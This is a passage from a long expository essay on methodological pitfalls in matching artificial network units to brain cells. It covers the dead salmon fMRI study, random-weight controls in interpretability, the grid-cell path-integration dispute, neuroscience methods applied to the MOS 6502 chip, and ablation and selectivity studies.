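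### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists had a similar problem with brain scans. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested every voxel (a small block of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a significant difference at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

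With that many tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance. Scanner noise also affects neighbouring voxels together, and standard processing blurs them further, so false positives can form a convincing cluster.

The group then corrected for multiple comparisons in two ways. The first method limits the share of reported findings that are likely to be false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k of them if the k-th is at most

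(k / m) · q,

where m is the number of tests and q is the tolerated share of false findings. For all 16 voxels to survive with q at 0.05, each would need a p-value below about 0.0001, ten times stricter than the original threshold. The second method limits the probability of even one false finding anywhere in the scan. Neither method left a single voxel, even when the group relaxed both limits from 0.05 to 0.25.

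The mistake was common. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted how many fMRI papers from 2008 had made such a correction. The share was between 60 and 75 per cent in each of five journals, and 21 per cent at one conference session. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, which honours research that makes people laugh and then think, and a Scientific American blog post credits it with changing how neuroscientists think about correction.

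The same correction would not settle the argument about number and face units. The salmon's brain didn't respond to the photographs, whereas an untrained network responds to every picture and gives the same response each time that picture is shown. Correction removes results caused by noise, but it leaves a random unit's arbitrary preferences in place if the researchers use enough pictures. For number units, a stricter threshold could make things worse, because it makes it harder for a unit to show an effect of number but easier for it to pass as having no effect of style.

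### Random language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to interpretability, defining a dead salmon as a case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In its first example, several components of activity in a copy of BERT, an early language model, with random weights correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, and the paper treats them as the easy case. In the harder cases, a trained network does far better than chance but no better than one with random weights.

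The remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

Comparing a trained network with twenty copies that have random weights is enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses 100 such copies to test probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activity. Probes for the sentiment of a review beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

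This doesn't mean that the other layers lack such information. Words like "awful" reveal a lot about a review, and much of what distinguishes them survives random processing. The comparison measures how much the trained layers add to what was already in the input. Sometimes it supports the claim that training contributes something. Probes on a small model called Pythia could partly predict the latitude and longitude of places from the initial word vectors. The predictions got worse after those vectors passed through random layers, and they were clearly better after trained layers than after random ones.

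*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test of sparse autoencoders, the method Gorton used to find the missing curve features. The researchers trained autoencoders on versions of Pythia with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, some with their normal weights and others with random ones. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a language model read texts that activated it and wrote an explanation. The language model then saw texts with certain words marked and used the explanation to judge whether those words had activated the feature.

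For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a word entered the trained network as fresh random numbers, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores in this control were close to chance. The features of the random networks therefore did respond consistently to something, and the language model was not finding patterns in pure noise.

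They mostly responded to particular words. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature,

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t,

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on word or word fragment t. The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. The standard score misses this difference, because "responds to the word *Tuesday*" is easy to explain and easy to check.

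Earlier studies had more encouraging results. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues (2023) could tell trained from random one-layer transformers by such scores, and their own tests showed a clearer gap in the smallest Pythia models. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Their explanation is that many concepts in language belong to rare words, which a random network can keep apart, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare or correspond to any one part of the input.

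Heap and colleagues also consider the defence that the autoencoder may be correctly describing what a random network does, since such a network performs a simple computation by preserving the differences between words. The paper's original title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still cites, fits this defence better than the current title does. Even if the defence is right, a high score does not show that training produced a feature.

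### Controls for apophenia

An untrained control is the most important safeguard for claims about learning, but researchers have to decide what to randomise. Heap and colleagues found that a trained network was more similar to networks with new random weights, matched to its own in typical size, than to its actual starting point. Comparing it only with the starting point would have made training look more important. Keeping the trained word vectors in one control and randomising them in another also helps separate the effect of the vectors from that of the later layers.

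To estimate how many units would count as face units by chance, a researcher can keep the same network, randomly reassign the labels "face" and "object" to the pictures, and repeat the whole analysis, including the selection of units. Baek and colleagues shuffled responses only for units they had already selected as face units. Those units would look more selective before shuffling than after, even if they had passed the selection by chance.

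Researchers can select units with one set of pictures and measure their selectivity with another, as Baek and colleagues did with new faces, so that the same chance responses aren't counted twice. This is a good control for noise, but not for arbitrary preferences, which carry over to new pictures of the same kind. The new pictures should therefore also differ in ways that wouldn't matter if the proposed label were right, such as the size of the dots when testing whether a unit responds to number.

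Blind rating controls for the human judge's bias, and Goh and colleagues used a form of it to test CLIP's Trump unit. To test a match with the brain, a rater could label a mixture of units from trained and untrained networks without knowing which units were trained or which neurons neuroscientists had reported. A second person would then compare the labels with the neuroscience literature. The mixture needs untrained units because a rater who finds 76 per cent of a trained network's units interpretable might also find 70 per cent of the untrained ones interpretable.

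## Can a researcher's design choices produce the match, as critics say of grid cells?

The number and face units appeared in untrained networks. A trained network can mislead in another way, if researchers adjust it until they find the neuron they hoped to find. Critics say this happened with grid cells, which several groups have reported in networks trained to navigate.

### Grid cells and path integration

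A grid cell fires when an animal is at any point in a hexagonal lattice across the floor, arranged like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb. Neuroscientists described these cells in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. The cells form groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but different positions, so together they cover the floor. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires at one or a few places.

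Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements, as people do when crossing a dark room. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why grid cells suit this task. If one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next cell to fire is always the one whose lattice lies a step further north, whichever lattice point the animal started from. Place cells that each fire at one place would make the update just as easy, but the brain would need a separate cell for every place.

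Experiments also support the link between grid cells and path integration. Removing one type of receptor from the region disrupted grid cells but spared other cells that respond to position, and the animals became worse at path integration. The peer reviewers of Dorrell and Whittington's paper thought it overstated such evidence, and the two researchers agreed to soften the claim.

If grid cells are a good solution to path integration, a network trained on the task might develop them too. This would be strong support for universality, because a record of speeds and directions contains nothing like a lattice.

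### Three networks with grid-like units

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units, which feed back into each other and so can store information over time. At each moment the network received the speed and direction of a simulated animal and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. The researchers penalised large weights and high activity during training, and added random noise to the units.

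Cueva and Wei then mapped each unit's average activity across the arena and sorted the maps by eye. Some looked like lattices, though with only a few repeats. In a square arena the lattices tended to be rectangular, whereas those of real grid cells are hexagonal even there. Cueva and Wei suggested that rats raised in a single square room might develop square lattices. Lattices appeared only with both the noise and the penalty on activity.

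Banino and colleagues published a larger model in *Nature* the same year. They trained it to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells with Gaussian fields, each most active at one place and gradually less active further away. The grid-like units were in a layer after the recurrent one, and the researchers used 50 per cent dropout during training, which randomly switches off half the units at each step.

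They measured the resemblance with a grid score, which correlates the pattern of repeats in a unit's map with rotated copies of that pattern. A hexagonal lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees but not after 30, 90 or 150, so the score rises with correlation at the first two angles and falls with correlation at the other three.

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues used the same score but a different target. Their simulated place cells had fields shaped like a difference of Gaussians, with a peak of activity in the centre and a ring of suppression around it. When the units' activity could not be negative, their recurrent networks developed much clearer hexagonal lattices. They also found that Banino and colleagues' hexagonal patterns were indistinguishable from smoothed random noise.

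The journal version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, lists among its highlights that networks trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells. The highlights do not mention the shape of the target.

### Eleven thousand more networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tried to estimate how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained over 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, using four recurrent architectures, four activation functions, three training algorithms and five kinds of training target. A network passed the navigation test if its error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. This criterion is generous because a triangular pattern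 that never repeats can also score highly.

Most of the networks learned to path integrate. Of those, Schaeffer and colleagues say that fewer than 10 per cent had any possible grid-like unit. The results depended almost entirely on the target:

| What the network had to output | Did lattices appear? |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | No |
| Distance and direction from a home point | No |
| Place cells with Gaussian fields | No more than in smoothed noise |
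| Difference of Gaussians, both the same height | No |
| Difference of Gaussians, heights adjusted | Rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes, one field per cell, all the same width | Yes, at suitable widths |
| Difference of softmaxes, several fields per cell, varied widths | No |

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the earlier papers by Sorscher's group described the target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but the code used a difference of softmaxes, which rescale a set of activities so that they add up to 1. The version described in the papers produced no grid cells.

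The last row of the table most weakens the comparison with the brain. Real place cells often have several fields, and their fields vary in width. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks still path integrated well but formed no lattices. Even the networks that did form lattices developed only one module, and its spacing depended on the width the researchers chose for the place fields, so a model like this can't predict the spacing of real grid cells.

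The overall figure of under 10 per cent deserves less weight than the breakdown, because it depends on how many runs used each kind of target. More runs with the difference of softmaxes would have raised it. The group concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, so its choice wasn't biased against grid cells. But its list of settings doesn't include the noise and the penalty on activity that Cueva and Wei had found necessary. The first row is therefore good evidence about coordinates as a target in general, but not a repeat of Cueva and Wei's experiment.

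### Why the shape of the target matters

The explanation comes from Sorscher and colleagues' own theory, and it doesn't involve movement at all. Suppose the network's output is a weighted sum of its units' activity, and consider one unit whose activity at position x is g(x). The theory assumes that the output weights adjust quickly to whatever the units do. The unit is then most useful for reproducing the target if it maximises

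Σₓ Σₓ′ g(x) · C(x, x′) · g(x′),

with the sum of g(x)² held fixed. Here C(x, x′) measures how similar the target is at two positions. To calculate it, one multiplies each place cell's activity at x by its activity at x′ and averages over the cells.

If identical place fields cover the floor evenly and the walls have no effect, C depends only on the distance and direction between the two positions. The best g is then always a wave, a regular series of stripes across the floor. It is the wave that contributes most to the shape of a single place field.

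For a difference of Gaussians, let the central peak have height a and width s, and let the suppression around it have height b and width t. The strength of a wave with frequency k is proportional to

[a·s²·exp(−s²k²/2) − b·t²·exp(−t²k²/2)]².

With a plain Gaussian (b = 0), the strength is greatest at k = 0, which means uniform activity with no stripes. Subtracting a wider Gaussian mainly removes low frequencies. If the two Gaussians have equal volume (a·s² = b·t²), uniform activity has no strength, and the strongest wave has an intermediate frequency. With widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, for example, that wave's crests are about 78 centimetres apart. Doubling both widths would double that distance, so the researchers' choice of widths sets the spacing of the lattice.

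The formula also explains why equal heights fail. When t is twice s, the volumes balance only if the centre is four times as high as the surround. With equal heights, the surround is too strong and uniform activity dominates again. A difference of softmaxes balances automatically, since each softmax sums to 1.

So far this gives stripes, which could run in any direction. The lattice comes from requiring that activity never be negative. In the theory, this requirement adds a term that favours certain groups of three waves. If each wave is drawn as an arrow pointing in its direction, with a length proportional to its frequency, the three arrows form a closed triangle. When the waves have the same frequency, the triangle must be equilateral, and the three sets of stripes cross at 60 degrees. Their peaks add up at the points of a hexagonal lattice.

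Velocity plays no part in this argument, so a network that doesn't path integrate should develop lattices too. Sorscher and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a shallow network that only had to reproduce the place cells.

### The reply and the reply to the reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new results were no surprise. They wrote that grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should", and are absent when it predicts they should be. They also disputed two findings. The first was that small changes to the width of the place fields make grid cells vanish, but they showed networks in which grid cells appeared at widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. The second was that Gaussian targets don't produce lattices, but they released code in which such targets produced square lattices.

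Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, reran both tests. They enlarged their networks from 1,024 to 4,096 units to match the reply, tried widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, and again found that grid cells depended heavily on the width. The groups seem to disagree about widths of 11 to 13 centimetres as well as the wider range, which would make their results incompatible. Schaeffer's summary of the 2022 paper says that 12 centimetres works well and that 11 and 13 do not.

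The code for Gaussian targets uses an architecture like that of Banino and colleagues, with 50 per cent dropout. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the network path-integrated as well as before. Changing the learning rate or the training algorithm also removed the lattices. The released code does produce lattices, but they depend on further choices that the theory doesn't mention.

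The critics also tested whether the theory correctly predicts when grid cells appear. As it predicts, difference-of-Gaussians targets produced no lattices outside a certain range of heights, but most networks inside that range had none either. In a dense search of 1,086 runs, one had better grid scores than the usual difference of softmaxes, and two runs that differed from it only in their random starting point did badly. Networks with nonnegative activity also developed square lattices alongside hexagonal ones, although the theory predicts hexagonal lattices rather than square ones. These results contradict the word "precisely" in the reply, because the theory describes a necessary condition for grid cells in these networks but not a sufficient one.

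### Which criticisms stand up?

The main criticism holds. Training a network to path integrate is not enough to produce grid cells, though several prominent papers gave the impression that it was. The reply to the criticism effectively concedes this, because it says that grid cells appear only under the conditions set out in the theory, and those conditions concern the training target.

The choice of target produces the hexagonal lattices, but the path integration task aligns them. Dorrell and Whittington point out that without path integration, the same target produces lattices in two groups of orientations, 30 degrees apart, which nobody has observed in animals. When the network also has to path integrate, the lattices line up as they do in a real module. The critics therefore went too far when they wrote, on a 2022 conference poster, that the choice of target wholly determines what these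 networks learn.

Dorrell and Whittington are less worried than the critics about fine-tuning, since the brain might use the settings that work. They see the target as a more serious problem, because Gaussian fields describe real place cells better than fields with a ring of suppression do, and the explanation fails without that ring. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, likewise conclude that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from the ones in these networks.

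The defence of fine-tuning is reasonable for a theory of the brain, which only has to describe one system, but it doesn't help predict what other networks will contain. For that, the range of settings that produce grid cells matters more than the quality of the best match. If that range is narrow, most networks trained on the task won't have grid cells, however closely those in the successful networks resemble a rat's.

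The two systems also work differently. In the brain, a second population of cells responds to a combination of lattice position and direction of movement, and the measured connections between the two populations are consistent with these cells shifting the activity along as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies of trained networks in which units with striped maps do this instead. Those networks can path integrate without their grid units, so a researcher who inferred the grid units' function from the brain would have been wrong.

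Researchers have since produced grid cells in other ways. In 2022 Xu and colleagues got lattices from Gaussian targets by requiring equal steps across the floor to cause equal changes in the units' activity. The lattices disappeared when they removed this requirement. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues trained a network without place cells as targets and obtained several modules of grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that path integration, a precise code for position and biological limits such as low, nonnegative activity are together enough to produce grid cells.

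This list is more plausible than a difference of softmaxes, and it makes grid cells look less like an artefact of one target. But the critics' own model required several special features, including a fixed total level of activity, a penalty on the capacity used and a term that pushes the codes for different places apart. It is hard to say how many networks built for other purposes would have such features.

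### Selective matching

Selective matching means choosing the terms of a comparison after seeing which terms produce a match. A researcher can do this honestly. If she trains a network and sees shapeless maps, she may reasonably suspect that she chose a poor target, change it and try again. If she stops when a lattice appears, she will end up with a match as long as any of the settings she tries can produce one. The match is then nearly as likely if grid cells are rare in such networks as if they are common, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

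Besides the architecture and the target, the researcher chooses which units to show and how to score the match. Among 4,096 units, even smoothed noise will produce a few convincing maps. The score matters because the same kind of network can be an excellent model of the entorhinal cortex by one measure and a poor one by another. In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues used an encoding model to predict the activity of mouse entorhinal neurons from networks trained with a difference-of-softmaxes target, and the predictions were nearly as good as those from other mice. But Schaeffer and colleagues report that networks with that target have few grid units and only one module.

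Even when the brain area is fixed, it can be difficult for a comparison to fail. The entorhinal cortex has grid cells, cells that respond to walls, cells with striped maps and many cells with irregular maps. Cueva and Wei found all four kinds among their model's 100 units and cited a biological counterpart for each. The result is an interesting description of the whole population, but it is hard to think of a map that would have counted against the model.

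A peer reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington wrote that a model can test what grid cells are for if biology fixes its settings, or help find the settings if we already know what the cells are for. Researchers who try to do both at once can adjust the settings until their preferred function produces grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington replied that nearly every theory has settings to fit, and that a theory that works only in a narrow range may still be correct there. This is true, but the reviewer's point still applies to any claim that the task explains the cells.

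The networks discussed earlier are less exposed to this problem. InceptionV1 and CLIP were built to classify images, so nobody adjusted them to produce curve detectors or a Spider-Man unit. But researchers still chose which units and brain area to compare, and how to measure similarity.

### What should researchers report?

Researchers would help readers most by publishing every setting they tried, including those from unpublished early experiments. For each setting, separate columns should show whether the network learned the task and whether it developed the unit, since a network that fails at the task provides little evidence about whether the task produces the unit. The results should be broken down by target and architecture, because a single percentage mostly reflects which settings the researchers tried most often. Running each setting from several random starting points would show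 whether a success is repeatable.

A paper should report scores for every unit in the layer beside scores for smoothed noise, and give the share of units that match nothing. Cueva and Wei deserve credit for showing the maps of all the units in their trained networks in an appendix. It would also help if researchers stated the score, threshold and brain area in advance and reported which of these changed later. Publishing the code matters too, because without it nobody could have discovered that the difference of Gaussians was really a difference of softmaxes.

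As Schaeffer and colleagues say, there is no harm in openly tuning a network to produce grid cells, and doing so can show which conditions are needed. But the tuned network then has to be tested on something else. One of the eLife reviewers mentions such a test. In 2025 Redman and colleagues reported small differences in orientation and spacing among the grid cells of a single module, and found loosely similar differences in Sorscher and colleagues' network. Because the network was older than the finding, nobody had adjusted it to fit, so the modest resemblance is better evidence than the lattices themselves.

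## What did each field find when it tested the other's methods?

Researchers could argue about number units and grid cells for years partly because nobody knew beforehand how the networks worked. But engineers designed every part of a computer chip, so an electrical engineer can tell at once if a neuroscience method gives the wrong idea of how it works.

### A microprocessor in place of a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip's circuits under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours,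 and recorded the transistors' activity as each game loaded.

Jonas and Kording began with lesions, the classic way to find out what a part of the brain is for. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Other transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors help with simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and are not specific to any one game, but a neuroscientist might have labelled one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording expect that the pattern would not carry over to other games, so the label would probably fail even on the same chip.

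Jonas and Kording also measured tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity depends on some property of the stimulus. They counted how often each transistor switched on and plotted this against the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightness levels. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arises because both the image on the screen and the chip's calculations change from one stage of a game to another.

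The other methods gave results that look much like those from real brains:

| Method | Result on the chip | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Correlating the activity of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall | Very simple interactions produce the same pattern |
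| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the calculation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | The method missed at least one real influence |
| Summarising all activity as six patterns over time | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Knowing that these signals exist doesn't explain the calculation |

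Several of these results are true. The clock and the read-write signal are important to how the chip works, and the wiring diagram made the simulation possible. The methods were much worse at revealing that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, which is what an electrical engineering student would learn first.

The tuning curves are most relevant to matches between artificial units and brain cells, because most of those matches are based on tuning. By a loose enough standard, a transistor tuned to a certain brightness matches cells in the visual system, but nobody would conclude from this that the next chip will also have such a transistor.

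### Is a chip too unlike a brain?

Jonas and Kording expected readers to object that a brain is not a processor. They list many differences themselves, including the number of inputs to each element and the fact that a small team designed the chip in a few years. They reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It is small, it behaves the same way every time, and researchers can record from or disable any part of it. If a method fails under these conditions, they see little reason to trust it more on a brain.

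*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist, gives a better version of the objection. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so that a programmer can write a game without thinking about transistors, and the same program can run on different hardware. Single transistors are therefore unlikely to have much to do with Donkey Kong. Evolution and learning can't separate levels, because they change an animal's behaviour only by gradually changing its neurons. The blogger suggests that this ties neurons' activity more closely to the animal's surroundings. Training an artificial network also makes many small changes to the weights, each chosen for its effect on the output. This would explain why researchers find meaningful units in networks and brains but not in chips.

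The blogger offers this as a guess and asks whether anyone has argued it more rigorously. Some of the supporting evidence is good, particularly experiments that erase a specific memory in an animal, because researchers change the brain and predict the result. Other evidence, such as the Jennifer Aniston neuron, comes from the kind of recording that Jonas and Kording question. Number units also appear in untrained networks with random weights, so learning can't be the only reason units seem tuned to something.

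The curve detectors in InceptionV1 provide a small test of the blogger's view. Their tuning agreed with the procedure that Olah and colleagues read from the weights, so tuning curves led to the right account of these units, but not of the brightness-tuned transistors.

### Do selective units matter more?

When neuroscientists find a highly selective neuron, they often assume that it is important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption on artificial networks. For each unit they calculated

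(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average response to its favourite class of images and μ_rest is its average response to all the others. A score of 0 means that the unit responds equally to every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one. They then removed each unit by fixing its output at zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, where 1 means the two always rise together. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers. There was also no sign that selective units mattered more in a larger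 network trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or the images that excite them most, "may be misleading".

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy for youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

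For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. This figure alone could mislead, because the worst of 365 results will look bad even if the damage is random. However, the classes that suffered were usually related to what the unit responded to. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also harmed its recognition of fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but found it a good guide to its largest effect on any single class.

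*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a similar result for groups of units. A network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy. Removing the four units most important for this task, out of 512 in a layer, reduced accuracy to 64.0 per cent, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 53.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The network's accuracy over all the classes hardly changed. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* reports that, in a network for recognising faces, the units selective for particular people contributed most to telling faces apart, even after the researchers had switched off a random share of all units.

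Both sides of this dispute measured selectivity for classes, such as "bedroom", and Morcos and colleagues say their result may not apply to features. A curve detector, for example, should have low class selectivity, since curves appear in most kinds of photograph. The closest evidence on features is a 2018 study by Ukita, cited in *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), in which removing the units most selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. The brain cells that resemble early units are selective for orientation, so the negative result for classes should not count for much against them.

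### Training networks without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos point out limits to testing a unit by removing it from a trained network. If several units do the same job, removing one has little effect, even if the job is essential. And a network that learned to rely on a unit will perform worse without it, but might have performed just as well if it had never developed that unit.

To get around both problems, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training. Training normally minimises a measure of the network's errors. They minimised

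errors − α × (average selectivity of the units),

so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without any loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 per cent. In a network trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity actually raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. They also checked whether the networks had merely moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had mostly gone from those too.

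In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks develop class-selective units at all by following a ResNet-50 throughout its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell quickly in the early and intermediate layers and stayed high only near the output. Discouraging selectivity from the beginning made the final network significantly less accurate, but discouraging it only after the fifth pass made little difference. They conclude that the selective units in the earlier layers of a finished network are remnants of a stage when they were useful, perhaps as crude shortcuts to the answer. Near the output, by contrast, removing selective units always did more damage than removing random ones.

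A feature could therefore be universal, appearing in every network that people train in the usual way, and still do very little in the finished networks. A counterpart in the brain might then correctly indicate that the feature will recur but mislead us about what the networks use. This possibility also limits how far the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi apply, because they guarantee partners only for units that the task uses.

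### Stronger hypotheses

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), the same two researchers argue that interpretability relies too much on intuition, and that an attractive picture can give a feeling of understanding even if it is inaccurate. They call for falsifiable hypotheses and show how to improve one in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function" is too vague to test. "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons" is testable but weak, because such neurons could exist for other reasons and some will appear by chance. A better version is that removing these neurons will reduce the network's accuracy.

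The strongest version of these tests uses curves. If the network needs single curve-selective units to recognise round objects, removing each one should harm recognition in proportion to its selectivity. If the network instead relies on combinations of units, removing a curve direction spread over many units should do more harm than removing the single units. Either result would count against one of the two accounts.

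Most claims about brain counterparts are still at the second stage, where the claim is that a cell and a unit with similar tuning both exist. A claim at the last stage might be that silencing the curve patches in V4 impairs a monkey's recognition of round objects more than its recognition of angular ones, and that removing curve detectors has the same effect on a network. Such a match would be far less likely to arise by accident, but the experiment would be hard to do in an animal.

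### A recount of object detectors

Psychologists have also questioned whether selective units are as selective as researchers say. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures of selectivity on the same units in AlexNet. The group, which included Jeffrey Bowers, recorded how 5,210 units responded to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly.

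One common measure, precision, is the share of one category among the 60 images that excite a unit most. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if that share was above 75 per cent. But the classes in Gale and colleagues' set averaged about 720 images, so a unit could get a perfect score even if it didn't respond to more than nine-tenths of the images in its supposed category. The index that Morcos and colleagues used has a similar weakness. A unit whose average response is 1 for lamps and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.82, whether it responds moderately to every lamp or very strongly to one lamp in ten and not at all to the other lamps.

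Gale and colleagues preferred measures from signal detection, which count both hits and false alarms. One of them is

informedness = (share of the category's images above a threshold) + (share of other images below it) − 1.

By these measures, even the most selective units missed many members of their category, responded to many other images, or both. None was nearly as selective as the units that Bowers and others had found in networks trained to remember lists of words. Some of those units responded more strongly to every word containing a certain letter than to any word without it. Gale and colleagues got similar results for units that earlier studies had described as object detectors in two other networks, one of which was GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1.

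They conclude that convolutional networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. This is convincing if "object detector" means a unit that could identify one of ImageNet's categories by itself, but it doesn't show that the units detect nothing. A perfect wheel detector would respond to cars, bicycles and tractors, so it would have a high false-alarm rate as a detector of any one of them.

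The recount also weakens comparisons with human concept cells. A unit might respond to 90 per cent of the images in one class and 0.1 per cent of the images in each of 999 others. If the classes were the same size, more than half of the images that excited the unit would come from the other classes. A neuron with the same false-alarm rate, tested on 80 pictures of other things, would have a 92 per cent chance of responding to none of them. The neuron would therefore look like a much better detector than the unit, even though the two behave identically.

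### Do feature visualisations help people?

Much of the evidence about what a unit responds to comes from feature visualisation, so its reliability affects nearly every match. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the technique with methods that vision scientists use to study perception. They showed people synthesised images that excite a unit in InceptionV1 strongly and others that excite it very little, then asked which of two new photographs excites the unit more. In another condition, the examples were also photographs.

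People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the examples were synthesised images and 92 per cent of the time when they were photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also answered more confidently and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesised images. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64 per cent of cases with synthesised images and 84 per cent with photographs. When there was only one example, the share of correct choices fell to 65 per cent with synthesised images and 73 per cent with photographs.

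The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave the same result. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that the method's inventors had picked as especially clear were not significantly easier than random ones, which counts against the suspicion that published examples are unusually good.

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by choosing the new photographs from those that excite the unit most and least. People would probably do worse with photographs from the middle of the range. The design may also favour photographs as examples. If a unit responds to fur, the photographs that excite it will mostly show dogs, and someone can choose the new picture of a dog without realising that the unit responds to fur. Feature visualisation is supposed to separate the cause of a response from things that accompany it, but this test did not measure whether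 it does.

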